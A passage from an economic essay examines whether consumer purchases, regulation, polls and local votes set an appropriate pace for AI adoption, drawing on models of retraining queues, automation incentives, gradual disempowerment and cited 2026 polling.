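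Gans's argument does little to show that buyers choose the right speed. Ignoring what others learn from their experience would lead buyers to adopt too slowly, while ignoring the harm to others would lead them to adopt too fast. These two errors would cancel out only by luck. When a harm appears, buyers who don't suffer from it have no reason to stop, so the case for learning by use requires a regulator who will step in.

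*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from use and from the passage of time. It considers an AI company that stands to gain more from success than society does, or to lose less from failure, and that may know more than the regulator. The paper recommends a cap on how far the company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Of the policies considered, this gives society the best worst-case outcome.

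The regulator doesn't need to push a company that stays below the cap. If a company that is more willing to take risks than society still holds back, it has a reason that society would share, such as private evidence of danger or the chance of getting bad news soon.

Buyers could still set the pace below such a cap, but someone else would have to choose the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that choice to democratic debate. They also think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature, because continued scaling has taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

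### Speed and retraining

Even if buyers chose the right amount of AI in the end, they could get there too quickly. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) keeps the final amount of automation fixed and changes only the speed. In its model, AI eventually automates 35 per cent of all work, following a logistic curve like the one Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn. Displaced workers must retrain before they can take new jobs, and the retraining system can place at most about 2.6 per cent of the workforce each year.

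| | Slower transition | Faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced in the peak year (% of workforce) | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same people as a share of the workforce | 2.5% | 8.2% |

At the peak of the faster transition, AI displaces workers more than three times as fast as the system can place them. As the queue grows, more people give up and retire early or claim disability benefits. In a country with 100 million workers, the faster transition would drive nearly six million more people out of the labour force.

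Each displaced worker also delays the others in the queue. At the peak of the slower transition, displacing one more worker costs that worker 1.22 years of average earnings and costs everyone else in the queue a total of 1.29 years. The employer that automates the job doesn't pay for the longer queue, and neither do the customers who buy its cheaper products. Displacing a worker five years after the peak would cost the others only 0.46 years, so some automation is worth doing but worth postponing.

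The faster transition can still be better. Levy Yeyati estimates that it is worthwhile if the rest of the move to full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 per cent. He compares this with OECD projections that imply gains of roughly 4 to 9 per cent over ten years, so the actual gain could be above or below the threshold. With twice the retraining capacity, the required gain falls to 3.4 per cent, which is below that range. A government that wanted the benefits of AI early could therefore expand retraining instead of slowing AI down.

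These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If AI eventually takes over 25 per cent of work instead of 35, the required gain is only 3.8 per cent. The retraining capacity is also assumed rather than measured. The calculation counts a dollar lost by a dismissed worker the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder.

### What delay costs

Delay harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. They can't register their wishes in the market either, since nobody can buy a product that its developer hasn't released.

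Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but has a 2 per cent chance of having a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people before hospitals could withdraw it. A year of testing would find the fault. Waiting would cause about 1,000 deaths and prevent 400 on average, so hospitals should start using the system now. If the chance of a fault were 10 per cent, waiting would prevent 2,000 deaths on average and be worthwhile. Andreessen's description of slowing AI as a form of murder leaves out the deaths that delay prevents.

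Even the prospect of stricter rules can hold back useful inventions. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it emerged that product liability might be extended. Buyers who ignore harm to others may adopt AI too fast, but a cautious regulator may delay it too much if it is blamed for accidents and not for delays.

### Unequal dollar votes

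Purchases also give some people far more influence than others. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated that the top tenth of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in 2025, up from about 36 per cent three decades earlier. If their share were exactly half, the average person in that group would spend nine times as much as the average person outside it.

The government's Consumer Expenditure Survey shows less concentration. In it, the top fifth of households by income account for roughly two-fifths of all spending, which would give the average household in that group two to three times as many votes as the average household below it. The survey probably misses some spending by the rich, while Moody's infers spending from data on income and wealth and so may overstate their share.

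Spending on chatbots may be more equal than spending in general, since rich people have little use for extra subscriptions. But AI also goes into insurance, travel, and other products on which the rich spend more. A worker who loses her job to AI will have less to spend just when she has the strongest reason to want AI to slow down.

### If AI replaces wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly everyone could lose influence in this way. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money will go mainly to whoever owns the AI. People could still join boycotts and strikes, but they would have less spending to withhold, and employers could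 use AI in their place.

Consumers' share of the economy could shrink without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose household spending is 70 in an economy of 100. If the economy grows tenfold while household spending doubles, people can buy twice as much, but their share falls from 70 to 14 per cent. Most production would then serve other buyers, such as AI companies building computing infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

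The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, which earlier technologies never did, and on most people having no other large source of income. A basic income or widely held shares could give them money to spend and therefore some influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but they worry that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens, even if they depended on it for their income.

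Human labour might also keep its value because people want some things only from other people, such as a concert by human musicians. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) sets out this possibility with a simple formula for how much a person values her consumption:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L is the quantity of human services. At first, machine-made goods are worth ten times as much as human services. But each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and machines can multiply while the number of people stays roughly the same. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, spending shifts towards people as machine output grows:

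| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending that goes to human labour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In the last row, machine-made goods are so plentiful that they cost almost nothing. People spend nearly all their money on each other's work, so workers keep their dollar votes.

Most of the essay argues that this probably won't happen. Land, natural beaches and patented products are scarce too. Armies, litigants and advertisers want to outspend their rivals, however much everyone already has. People also have limited time, and going to a human concert means giving up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 per cent.

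Forethought concludes that labour's share of income will probably approach zero in the long run, although wages could rise. That would be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Even if labour's share stayed high, most of it might go to a few star performers, leaving everyone else with little influence over what the economy produced.

### Firms that lay off their own customers

Workers are also customers, so firms that replace them through automation can ruin their own market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competing firms may keep automating even if they all foresee this.

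Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. The firm saves $70 by replacing her. She makes up $30 of her lost pay elsewhere, so her income falls by $70. She would have spent half of that on her industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that replaced her loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

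If the extra cost of adapting AI to a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks. All ten firms would earn more if they stopped at 35 per cent, but any one of them could then gain by automating more. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition therefore leads firms to automate more than is good even for them.

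Dollar voting fails here because the lost sales hurt firms that kept their staff as much as the firm that dismissed its workers, so a fall in demand gives no single firm a reason to automate less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would support displaced workers without changing the incentive to automate, and that only a tax on each automated task would remove it.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and that wages never adjust. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions, firms still automate too much in many cases. Their measure of the loss counts profits and wages but leaves out what shoppers gain from lower prices. They also acknowledge that new kinds of work have usually replaced old ones, and if that happens quickly enough this time, little demand will disappear.

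### Users who think AI is moving too fast

People can also say directly what speed they want. In a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast.

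Many of these people must use AI themselves. Pew found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. Even if every non-user thought AI was developing too fast, at least 14 per cent of adults would have to be users who agreed. If Edison Research's later figure of 65 per cent weekly use is right, the minimum rises to 29 per cent.

A person can use AI and want it to slow down without contradicting herself. If she gave up her chatbot, she would lose its help, and AI would develop at almost the same speed. She may also have concerns that her subscription hardly affects, such as her job or whether people can keep control of AI. About eight in ten adults in the poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to ensure such control. Some users may feel pressure to keep up, like the parents who would pay for an AI subscription but preferred a ban for all students.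 Since the pollsters asked about development, not deployment, some respondents may be happy with today's assistants but worried about future models.

Polls are weak evidence too. People can answer "too fast" without giving anything up, and the answer doesn't show how much slower they want AI to develop or what they would sacrifice for it. Polls also count mild and strong preferences equally. About half the respondents also considered promoting technological innovation highly important, so many may want AI to slow down only if the benefits continue. The gap between the parties may partly reflect opinions of President Trump, who opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

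Still, eight times as many people chose "too fast" as "too slow", a difference far too large for the margin of error of 2.9 percentage points to explain. Pollsters could learn more by including trade-offs in the options, as Bursztyn and colleagues did when they asked students about leaving TikTok together. They might ask whether people would accept a two-year delay in new medical treatments in return for slower automation of office work. But the answers would still be hypothetical, because no researcher can carry out the winning choice for a whole country.

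### Local votes and government orders

Some Americans have voted on AI's physical expansion. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states in November 2026, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Unlike purchases, these votes counted each person equally and included people who never use AI.

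The results are weaker evidence of the speed people want. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, and someone can vote against a data centre for those reasons while using ChatGPT every day. A town can also keep a data centre out without stopping the company from building it elsewhere. Many towns would have to refuse before developers ran short of sites, though even a few refusals can cause delays.

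The federal government has acted much more directly than the QuitGPT campaign, which never took a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

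This power over releases doesn't make the government accountable to the public for their speed. In early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31 per cent of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39 per cent said they could trust neither party to do a good job. A voter who wants AI to slow down also has to choose between candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and much else. Her vote bundles these issues together, as the Microsoft subscription did with Copilot, so the winner can't tell from it how fast she wants AI to be deployed.
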